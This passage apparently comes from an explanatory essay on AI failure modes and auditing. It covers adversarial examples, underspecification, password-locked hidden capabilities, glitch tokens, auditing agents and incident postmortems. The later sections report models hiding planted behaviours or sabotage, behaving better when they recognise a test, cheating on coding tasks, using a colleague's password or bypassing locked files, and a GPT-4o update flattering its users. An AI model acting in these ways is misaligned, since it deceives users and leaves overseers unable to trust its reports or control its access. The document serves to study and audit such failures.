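| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (ten classes of small pictures) | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
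|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule version is stronger evidence, even though its scores are lower. If the rule labels every dog as a cat, a network that relied on what people can see would call real dogs cats and score worse than guessing. The new network could only have learned to recognise real dogs from the invisible changes, so those changes must contain something that also occurs in ordinary photographs and predicts the class.

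This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn the same faint patterns, so reversing one of those patterns in an image makes both misclassify the image.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found another kind of adversarial example. He searched for changes that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same task. These changes fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a fresh network only 0.8% of the time, whereas changes found in the usual way fooled a fresh network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his changes, the new network scored 2.5% on ordinary photographs, so the changes contained nothing useful to learn.

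He also constructed a task with no subtle patterns. The pictures were either all black or all white, apart from some noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels were wrong. After one pass through the data, the network was close to a simple, robust solution. After further training, when it fitted nearly all the wrong labels too, changing pixels by 0.01 reversed almost every answer.

In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted both results. They had claimed only that enough adversarial examples come from useful features for the problem to remain after developers fix the bugs. Later papers still disagree about how useful these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if they were as useful as ordinary visual features, a network could learn good general representations from them alone, and concludes that they are not. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created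 Equal* (2026) keeps both categories, bugs and features, but uses "adversarial bugs" only for blind spots specific to one set of weights.

Neither explanation provides a list of defects. Nakkiran uses "bug" to mean an oddity of one trained network that does not reflect the data. He could produce such oddities for nearly any picture, and unlike the bug in binary search, they had no faulty line of code to correct. If the cause is instead a useful feature, the network has done what its developers trained it to do, and removing its dependence on the feature may reduce accuracy on normal photographs.

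The patterns may also be artefacts, meaning regular effects of how an instrument processes its input. Lens flare, for example, is an artefact of photography. A knowledgeable viewer can work out from it where the sun was, but someone who took it for an object in the scene would be mistaken. Adversarial patterns could likewise be both predictive and misleading. If so, engineers who understood how a network produces them might correct for them or even use them. To test this idea, researchers need an account of that process.

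### Interference between features

One such account starts from superposition, a network's storage of more features than it has dimensions. "Feature" here means a property that the network represents internally, such as "has wheels", as a direction in the space of its intermediate numbers. In a space of d dimensions, at most d directions can be at right angles to one another. If the network stores more features than that, some directions overlap, and measuring one feature picks up a little of the others:

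$$v_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

Here h is the list of intermediate numbers, a_i is how strongly feature i is present, and v_i is its direction. The first term is the feature itself and the sum is interference. In ordinary pictures most features are absent, so the sum stays small. Suppose 200 features each overlap with "has wheels" by 0.05. An attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 adds 0.005 of interference per feature, but 1.0 in total, as if wheels were fully present.

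Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 internal units. When they changed the data so that the networks stored more features in superposition, the networks generally became easier to attack. When they used adversarial training to make the networks harder to attack, superposition decreased. They could not change superposition directly in ResNet18, a real image recogniser, but adversarially trained versions showed indirect signs of less superposition. Adversarial pictures also activated up to 2.8 times as many features in the last layer as normal ones.

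In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) predicted individual attacks on a network in a small artificial task. They calculated the most damaging change to the input from the overlaps between features alone, and a standard search found changes in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

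The evidence is weaker for realistic classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer near the end, and checked whether the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects. For example, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also raised its score for "ship" and lowered its score for "horse". When the narrow layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89, but the network classified only 58.7% of normal pictures correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation was 0.16. In networks without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay (a common penalty on large parameters) raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79, so the effect does not require a narrow layer. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, but not that it is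 always the cause.

The crowding is also present in recent models. Llama 3 8B, an openly available language model, represents text in 4,096 dimensions and chooses each piece of its output from a vocabulary of more than 128,000. These figures alone don't show how easy the model is to fool. Research also continues to find the weakness in image networks, including *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

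If superposition is a main cause, the flaws are spread throughout the network's parameters. The overlaps that an attacker exploits also let the network represent so much in so little space. Gorton and Lewis infer that developers would then have to trade a network's robustness against its capacity.

### Many networks fit the same data

Most of the failures described so far were found by searching for the worst possible change. A network can also fail without an attack, because its training data didn't determine how it should behave in some cases.

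Take an invented example with two parameters. A program estimates the temperature of food in a cold store from two thermometers, A and B, as w₁A + w₂B. In all the training data both thermometers show the true temperature T. The loss, as the average squared error, is then

$$L = (w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2 \cdot \overline{T^2}$$

where the bar denotes an average. Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 is perfect. The slope of the loss is the same for both weights, so each training step changes them by the same amount, and the difference between them stays as it was at the random start. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and one that starts at (−0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.2, 0.8).

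Both programs get a perfect score on a held-out test taken from the same data. Then somebody leaves the door open. Thermometer A and the food are still at 4 degrees, but thermometer B, near the door, shows 14. The first program outputs 7 degrees and the second outputs 12. The two programs have the same code, data and test score, and differ only because they started from different random numbers.

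D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). They looked for this problem in deep-learning systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They trained the same network several times on the same data, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, which sets the starting parameters among other things. After confirming that held-out performance stayed the same, they gave the networks stress tests.

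Some of these tests compared performance on different groups, such as patients with different skin types. Others used data that deliberately differed from the training data, such as blurred pictures or pictures from another camera. A third kind changed one detail that should not affect the answer and checked whether the answer changed. In all the applications, networks that had looked equivalent performed differently on these tests.

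The spread between the networks matters more here than the average drop in performance. If the training data were simply misleading, networks trained in the same way should all show the same defects. For example, D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous, so the ink was a sign of cancer in the training pictures, and a network that ignored it would have scored worse. With underspecification, by contrast, a model that behaves well in use may be among those with the best score, but the training procedure has no way to select it.

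A weakness that an inspector finds in one network may be missing from another trained the same way, which may have a different weakness. Bloch's bug, by contrast, was in every copy of the Java library. Retraining a network, even on identical data, can replace one set of latent conditions with another that nobody has examined.

Some flaws depend on the random seed, but others come from the data and recur in every network trained on them. When Stevinson and colleagues trained their image recognisers from five different starting points, the pattern of overlaps between classes was much the same each time, probably because cats resemble dogs in any collection of photographs. In their artificial task, they could control how strongly the data determined the pattern. When the inputs were unrelated, each network arranged its features differently, and an attack on one network worked on another 5% of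 the time. When the inputs were strongly related, the arrangements were nearly the same, and attacks transferred 98% of the time.

The experiments on underspecification date from 2020 and do not cover today's large language models, so they cannot show how much two training runs of a current chatbot would differ in stress tests. The argument doesn't depend on a network's size, though, because a held-out score cannot distinguish between models that share it.

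### Shortcuts

The skin-lesion network is a standard example of a shortcut, a rule that works on the usual tests but not under the conditions people care about. A student who passes an exam by memorising last year's answers has also taken a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning. It notes related problems in animal psychology, education and linguistics, and suggests that shortcuts may be common to all learning systems, including biological ones.

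Shortcuts can involve either of the two problems that D'Amour and colleagues distinguish. The data may favor a shortcut over the intended rule, as with the ink, or chance may determine which of the two the network learns. The researchers found that networks identical except for their random seed could learn different shortcuts.

A known shortcut comes closer to a discrete defect than any other flaw discussed here. An engineer can name it ("relies on ink"), describe the inputs on which it causes failure, and test a repair by removing the ink from pictures. But someone must first think of the shortcut, which is difficult because a network could use any features that happen to occur together in its training data, and nobody has thought of most of these combinations.

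### Kinds of input that occur once

Some inputs are hard because the training data contain very few like them. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, modelled a class such as "bird" as a mixture of many kinds of picture, for example different species seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few kinds are common and many are rare, so the distribution has a long tail. In a training set, many rare kinds appear exactly once.

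A network can get such a single example right only by memorising its label. Feldman calls a label memorised if the network gets it right after training on the full data but would probably get it wrong had that one example been missing:

$$\text{mem}(i) = P(\text{right on } i \mid \text{trained with } i) - P(\text{right on } i \mid \text{trained without } i)$$

Memorising is worthwhile if the kind will turn up again and pointless if the example was a freak. From one example nobody can tell which it is, so the most accurate policy is to memorise them all. Feldman proved that failing to do so has a price:

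$$\text{error} \ge \text{best possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{single examples the network gets wrong})$$

with all quantities averaged over possible datasets. The factor τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once among n training examples:

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

where α is the frequency of a kind. His numerical example has 50,000 kinds, of which the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the training examples are then the only one of their kind, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten classes, a network that merely guessed on these would get nine in ten of them wrong, which adds 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to its error. The best possible error is about 15%.

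That 15% is made up of kinds that are missing from the training data. For the distribution in the example, about 37,000 of the 50,000 kinds never appear in training. Each is extremely rare, but together they make up about 17% of new inputs, and the network can only guess at them. A held-out test would measure this error rate quite accurately. But of 10,000 test inputs, about 1,700 would be of unseen kinds, and nearly all of those would differ in kind from one another. Each failure would therefore reveal only one of tens of thousands of gaps and give little help in finding the next.

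The gaps in this model are discrete, since a developer could name a missing kind, collect an example and train on it. But there are far more missing kinds than any team could work through, and the number keeps growing as users find new things to photograph. Similarly, if a kind's only example is mislabelled, a network that memorises it will tend to be wrong about the whole kind, whereas a common kind has enough other examples to outweigh the mistake.

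Some evidence for the theory comes from training methods that protect privacy by limiting how much a network can memorise about any one example. Feldman cites a comparison in which such a method lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. He also argues that accuracy falls most for rare groups, which is consistent with what other researchers had observed.

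The model assumes that a network can learn little about a rare kind of input from other kinds, which is roughly true of arbitrary facts but less true of pictures. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far related proofs apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that networks can combine rare examples they have memorised. If so, a network that had seen one picture of a rare bird and one of an unusual kind of fog might recognise the bird in that fog, and counting everything missing from its training data as a failure would overstate how often it fails.

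## What can new prompting bring out of a model that testers did not know was there?

A language model with fixed parameters gives each possible answer y a probability p(y | x) that depends on the prompt x, and the software running it usually picks an answer at random according to those probabilities. A test score therefore depends on the prompts as well as the model. Researchers call the chance that a particular prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability, and they also use it to forecast rarer failures.

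### One added sentence

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to test questions. They did not change the model itself, text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model of that time.

| Task | Correct, question alone | Correct, with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic word problems) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
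| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Joining the last letters of four words | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8% | 64.6% |

A language model writes text one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. The added sentence led the model to write out intermediate steps first, instead of having to produce a number straight after the question. The researchers then sent the question and those steps back and asked for the final answer, so the prompt already contained most of the working.

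A tester who used only the plain questions would have concluded that the model could barely do multi-step arithmetic. A prompt with eight worked examples raised the MultiArith score beyond 78.7%, to 93.0%. The wording of the request for an answer also mattered. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 12.7% with one wording and 54.3% with "The answer is", without step-by-step reasoning in either case. Guessing would score about 50%, so the 12.7% score is presumably low because the marking program could not read many of the answers as yes or no.

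Developers have since trained models to write out such steps unprompted, so this particular sentence matters less now, but other differences between prompts still matter. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) measured models' knowledge of grammar both directly from their probabilities and through questions in a prompt. For base versions of Google's Gemma 3 in the best-resourced languages, accuracy was 47 percentage points higher with the direct method at 1 billion parameters, but only 7 points higher at 27 billion. Larger models seem less sensitive to the format of this test. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) found that the language of a text changes how well the same model appears to understand it, so a test in English may overestimate how well the model will work for speakers of other languages.

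Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed methods that people apply to a model after its main training, including better prompts, tools, and programs that choose among several answers. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain:

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Here C is the amount of computation used to train the model, and C′ is the amount needed to train a model that does equally well without the added method. Most methods had a gain above 5, and some above 20. Some methods needed fine-tuning, a short round of further training, but this typically took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single estimate.

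Only some of these gains came from abilities that the model already had. Step-by-step prompting, which had a gain above 9 on many tests, gives the model no outside help, whereas a calculator does. In both cases, a developer's tests before release can understate what people will later do with the model. As *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues, a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out how testers tried to bring them out is a claim about a testing configuration.

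### Abilities hidden behind a password

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) studies how reliably testers can bring out an ability. In the paper's terms, a model *exhibits* an ability if it does well on representative inputs, and *possesses* the ability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt. A request to translate like a professional is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability. An ability that the model possesses is *hidden* from anyone who does not know a prompt that works. Testers can therefore prove that a model possesses an ability by finding one reasonable prompt that works, but they cannot prove that it lacks the ability, however many prompts fail.

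Researchers know of few natural examples of such hidden abilities, so Greenblatt and colleagues made some. In one case, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write good solutions to programming problems when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the poor solutions of a much smaller model. The password stood in for a good prompt that testers had not discovered. They then tried to recover the ability by fine-tuning the model without using the password.

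On tasks with long answers, such as programming, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One example cannot teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because each short answer carries so little information. Demonstrations on one kind of problem often unlocked other kinds, even when the researchers had used a different password for each.

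The method failed or fell short in several situations:

- When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model surpassed that model but often stayed far below its own best performance, however many demonstrations it received.
- When the team had no demonstrations and could only reward correct answers, success depended on the starting point. A model that almost never solves a mathematics problem gives the training almost nothing to reward.
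- Demonstrations from a subject that the researchers had not locked did little to unlock the others.

Abilities that are hidden naturally may be harder to bring out. A password is a simple trigger, and the researchers had trained the hidden ability especially well, which may have made it easier to recover. In a small artificial task, models that had the password lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover the ability as models that acquired the lock later.

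Fine-tuning is therefore a good check for an ability that a tester already suspects, if somebody can demonstrate it well. It doesn't show the tester which abilities to suspect. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) offers a partial solution. In controlled settings, fine-tuning on a small, fixed set of examples brought out hidden behaviours, even though the examples did not closely match those behaviours and nobody had supplied the triggering context. Researchers have not yet compared the method with other ways of auditing a model.

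### Rare tokens: triggers that fit on a list

Engineers can list almost all the triggers of one kind in language models. Before text reaches the network, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network stores a row of numbers for each token. Engineers usually build the tokenizer from a separate, smaller collection of text. A string that is common there gets its own token, but it may be almost absent from the text used to train the network, in which case training hardly adjusts the token's numbers.

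The best-known example is the token "SolidGoldMagikarp". *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several other such tokens to their origins. Some tokens in StarCoder2, a code-writing model, came from a single document that repeated a string of placeholder Latin with no spaces. When Land and Bartolo asked OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o to repeat rare strings like these, the models often produced a different string or repeated themselves endlessly.

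The search for such tokens relies on a side effect of training. Many training programs shrink all the parameters slightly at each step, including the numbers that represent each token. Training also adjusts the numbers for tokens that appear in the text, but those for absent tokens drift towards zero. Land and Bartolo therefore ranked tokens by the size of their numbers. Where a model uses the same numbers for input and output, they instead measured how closely each token's numbers resembled those of tokens known to be unused. They then prompted the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2%, and counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more.

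To check this shortcut, they also tested 49,575 tokens of OLMo, an open model, and confirmed 191. The shortlist of 993 contained 175 of these, so it missed about 8%. For Llama 3 8B they confirmed 556 tokens out of 128,256, and in most models the confirmed share was between 0.1% and 1%.

These faults closely resemble Bloch's line 6. An engineer can name each token, find its row of numbers, and filter the string out of incoming text without affecting ordinary prompts. Some tokens that pass the repetition test still cause errors, so the list is inexact. The faults also come from the vocabulary and training data together. GPT-2 and GPT-J use the same tokenizer, but "SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed fault only in GPT-J.

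A list is possible because the vocabulary is finite and fairly small. But Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 10⁵¹ prompts of just ten tokens. Most of these are gibberish, yet even the meaningful ones are far too many to try, and a failure may depend on a combination of ordinary tokens.

### AI models that search for bad behaviour

Since people cannot try all these prompts, researchers use other language models to look for the ones that matter. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained "investigator" models to find a prompt that produces a given behaviour. Finding a prompt that produces a given answer is harder than getting an answer from a prompt, so the team ran many prompts through the target model and trained an investigator to predict each prompt from its answer. Further training favoured prompts that made the desired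 answer more probable. The investigators then tended to settle on one trick, such as telling the target to repeat a sentence, so later rounds penalised tricks they had already used.

With Llama 3.1 8B as the main target, the investigators achieved a hallucination rate of 85%, and succeeded more than 80% of the time with strange behaviours taken from a psychology manual. These figures measure how often a determined search succeeds, not how often an ordinary user would see the behaviour. The search also starts from a behaviour that somebody has described. Very rare behaviours are a further problem, according to the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, because the investigator hardly ever succeeds at first and so has few successes to train on.

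Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, searches more broadly. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. An auditor model then talks to the target model, playing the user and simulating any tools. A judge model scores the conversation for deception, flattery and other behaviours. Anthropic tried 111 such descriptions on 14 models.

Some models tried to report wrongdoing by the fictional organisation they worked for. They did this much less often when the system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) gave them less freedom to act, so a tester who gave them little freedom would have seen little of this behaviour. Some models also tried to report harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets or dumping clean water into the sea. Anthropic suggests that familiar story patterns may influence the models more than a consistent aim of reducing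 harm.

Automated search can also find behaviour that nobody planted and few people would think to test for. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an earlier auditing agent found that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk for long enough, very often begin to express spiritual bliss.

Bloom, a companion tool to Petri, measures how often a behaviour occurs once somebody has named it. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested the tool by instructing models to behave in ten odd ways and comparing them with the same models without those instructions. Bloom's scores distinguished the two versions for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model displayed about as often as the instructed one.

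Natural behaviours allow no such comparison, because nobody knows their true rate. The result also depends on which model plays the user. For one planted habit, growing more and more peppy, the two versions' scores differed by only 1 point when GPT-5 played the user, but by about 6 when other models did.

### What the auditors miss

Researchers need models with known flaws to measure how much auditors overlook. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*, planting one of 14 behaviours in each and training the models not to admit to them. An auditing agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. The team counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

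With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Access to summaries of Petri conversations lowered this to 30.9%, but the effect varied by behaviour. The agent detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, and a planted concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. The best tool, which used another model to generate many varied openings for the target to continue, raised overall success to 58.0%. Models trained to conceal a behaviour are probably harder to audit than models with an ordinary flaw. But the planted behaviours were strong and the agent knew there was one to find, which probably made the task easier.

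Human readers can catch some of what the agents miss. In another exercise, Anthropic had its auditors examine three models trained as saboteurs. The automated agent found only one, and a person who read some of the transcripts found the other two.

An auditor is a language model, so its prompt affects the result. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for reward hacking, here cheating on impossible programming tasks, and varied the auditor's background material. When the auditor could look at records of the target's performance on a related test, the average score for cheating rose with every pair of models, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. Most of the increase also appeared when the auditor saw only a short summary of the test, which may have given it ideas for tempting the target to cheat. When the auditor received a real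 codebase for inspiration, another pair's score fell from 4.8 to 1.3.

Making test scenarios more realistic can also change how models behave. Many models can recognise a test and may behave better during one, so Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) made its scenarios more lifelike. Claude models then mentioned being tested about half as often. But several models also took fewer drastic actions of their own accord, apparently because they missed opportunities to misbehave that were now buried in dull material. A lower score could therefore mean that a model behaved better or that it didn't notice the opportunity. Anthropic adds that the absolute scores depend on how many scenarios could provoke each behaviour, which is largely arbitrary.

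Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, started from real work. They took 100 public sessions in which people had used an AI to write software, cut each one partway through, and had an auditor continue it in the user's place. They tested three recent models in three situations, 900 audits in all:

- The user only asks questions, so the model should not change anything.
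- A file that the model needs to edit is locked.
- The model's own password for a shared project fails, but a colleague's is in a nearby file.

The unwanted behaviour occurred in 1% to 94% of audits, depending on the model and the situation. Changing the situation shifted a model's overall score for overstepping its instructions by 0.47 to 0.67 on a ten-point scale, while models in the same situation differed by at most 0.43. Each model also came out worst in a different situation: DeepSeek V4 Pro with the colleague's password, GPT-5.6 Terra with the locked file, and Kimi K3 with the questions. A ranking based on any one of these situations would have been misleading. When the project's instructions explicitly forbade getting round the lock, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped entirely but Kimi K3 sometimes still did it, and this difference did look like a stable property of the model.

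### From single failures to a list of failure modes

All these searches produce examples of bad behaviour, but a list of flaws would need patterns, such as "the model changes files when the user only asks questions". *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that helps people notice patterns they had not thought of, by picking out actions that are more common in one group of transcripts than in another. A person or model still has to decide whether the apparent pattern is real.

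Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, found that AI auditors often get this wrong. The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported patterns that are not real:

$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{false patterns reported}}{\text{all patterns reported}}\right]$$

The fraction is taken as zero if the auditor reports nothing. For several existing methods, the rate was between 0.4 and 0.95. A single transcript is good evidence that a model *can* misbehave in some way, but the auditors generalised from too few examples.

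To correct this, Madras and colleagues test each suggested pattern on fresh prompts. Each batch of tests yields a p-value, roughly the probability of results at least this striking if the pattern were not real. They convert it into a score, E = κp^(κ−1), where they choose κ between 0 and 1 beforehand. If the pattern is not real, E averages at most 1, and they can multiply the scores from successive batches. With κ = ½, a batch with p = 0.01 scores 5, and two such batches score 25.

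Suppose that an auditor has suggested K patterns and the team will accept a false discovery rate of at most α. It sorts the scores from highest to lowest and finds the largest k for which

$$k \cdot E_{[k]} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha}$$

where E_[k] is the k-th highest score. It then reports the top k patterns. With ten suggestions and α = 0.1, the right-hand side is 100. A single pattern needs a score of 100 to qualify alone, so three of the batches above would be enough but two would not. Four patterns with a score of 25 each would qualify together.

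In the experiments, this procedure kept the rate near its target of 0.1, but it found 36% fewer real patterns on average for the same number of queries. Madras and colleagues designed a more flexible version that recovers some of the loss. An auditing team can use either version to limit how many entries on its list are wrong, but not to estimate how many real patterns are missing, because, as Madras and colleagues note, true effects "usually cannot be enumerated or sampled from".

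### Is an undiscovered ability a flaw?

If there was a flaw in the model Kojima and colleagues tested, it was that the model got simple problems wrong when asked plainly, not that it had the arithmetic ability they brought out. In ISO 21448 terms, that flaw is a functional insufficiency, and the plain question is its triggering condition.

Dangerous abilities are harder to classify. A model that can find security holes in software is useful both to the people who repair them and to the people who exploit them. The ability seems to become part of a flaw when the developer gives it to people who will misuse it, or leaves it without suitable safeguards. One could argue that it is a latent condition even before anyone discovers it, just as an unlabelled tank of explosive gas is a hazard before anyone lights a match. But a plant can usually do without the tank, whereas the skill of finding security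 holes is closely tied to the skill of writing good software.

Tendencies are easier to judge than abilities, because one clear case is enough to show that something is wrong. A model that uses a colleague's password without permission has behaved badly, whatever else it can do. Some tendencies, though, are good or bad depending on the context. Anthropic accepts that reporting wrongdoing could in principle prevent serious harm, but considers it generally inappropriate for current models, partly because they often misunderstand the limited information they have.

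If a developer releases a model because tests found no dangerous ability, and a new prompt then brings one out, the safety assessment was wrong, whether or not we call the ability a flaw. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a "safety buffer", in which developers introduce protective measures before a model reaches the level of capability they consider hazardous. Setting the buffer requires an estimate of how much later methods might add, though not a list of undiscovered abilities. In their survey, a single method had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but no gain on many other language tests, so it is hard to know how wide to make the buffer.

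## When a deployed system fails, do investigators find a discrete cause?

Researchers produced most of the failures described so far on purpose, in experiments where they could repeatedly retrain a network or reword a prompt. When a product fails in use, investigators start from complaints and work backwards, often while millions of people are still using it. Companies and regulators have published accounts of four such incidents from 2025 and 2026: a period of poor answers from Claude, a ChatGPT update that flattered its users, robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses, and unintended actions by Claude on real websites. For each, we ask whether there was one cause, whether anyone found it, and whether the fix worked and lasted.

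### Three ordinary bugs that made a model look worse

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude complained of poor or inconsistent answers. The complaints looked at first like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), but Anthropic traced them to three separate bugs. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributed the problems to "infrastructure bugs alone" and denied that the company had ever lowered quality because of demand or server load.

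Much conventional software lies between a user and a neural network. One program sends each request to a suitable server, and Anthropic's servers use several makes of chip. After the network calculates its probabilities, another program picks the next token. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* attributes those issues to faulty request-routing logic, a misconfiguration that corrupted the output, and a miscompilation in a step called approximate top-k on Google's chips.

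Top-k selection keeps only the k most probable tokens, and the software then randomly chooses among them. An approximate version is faster but may occasionally miss one of those k tokens. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a particular chip. In a miscompilation, those instructions do something different from what the code specifies.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France. The network gives "Paris" a probability of 95%, "Lyon" 3% and "Nice" 1%, but faulty code then drops the top candidate. Retraining the network would not help, because it ranked the right answer first. But the user will probably see "Lyon" and conclude that the model has lost knowledge.

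All three bugs were discrete defects located outside the network's parameters, but they were not quick to find. In *Anthropic status*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a notice that one bug began to affect a small percentage of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 on 5 August. Its impact grew from 29 August, and Anthropic fixed it on 4 September. A second bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, from 26 August to 5 September. Because the bugs overlapped in time but affected different sets of requests, the complaints probably fitted no single pattern.

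Engineers also had to fix the same mistake in more than one place. By FAUN.dev's dates, Anthropic corrected the routing logic on 4 September, but the fix was not complete on Google's cloud service until the 16th and on Amazon's until the 18th. Anthropic undid the miscompilation for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for an older model, Opus 3, on the 12th. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log on its status page, the company saw no ongoing issues by 12 September and declared the incident resolved on the 17th.

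### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI's chatbot also failed, but in this case training had changed the model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

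OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave what sounds like a single cause: the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second and longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), described several changes acting together, including better use of user feedback, changes to ChatGPT's memory of its users, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately.

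OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their answers with several reward signals, each with its own weight, and making highly rated answers more likely. One of the update's changes added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

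An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this. Let Δᵢ be how much higher signal i rates a candid answer than a flattering one, and wᵢ the weight of that signal. The total difference is

$$\Delta = w_1\Delta_1 + w_2\Delta_2 + w_3\Delta_3 + \dots$$

Training favours candid answers as long as Δ is positive. Suppose the primary signal contributes +0.5 to Δ and each of two new signals contributes −0.3. With either new signal alone, Δ is 0.2 and the model stays candid. With both, Δ is −0.1 and training starts to favour flattery.

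Neither new signal is the sole cause in this example, because removing either one, or giving the primary signal more weight, would have prevented the problem. The real case was more complicated, since the changes also included fresher data and memory, which are not reward signals. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It did not report removing the changes one at a time, which would have been the obvious way to find out how much each contributed.

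The update had passed most of its checks. Results from OpenAI's automated tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but a trial that measures approval tends to reward flattery. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk with each new model before launch, felt that its behaviour was slightly off, mostly in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test specifically for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

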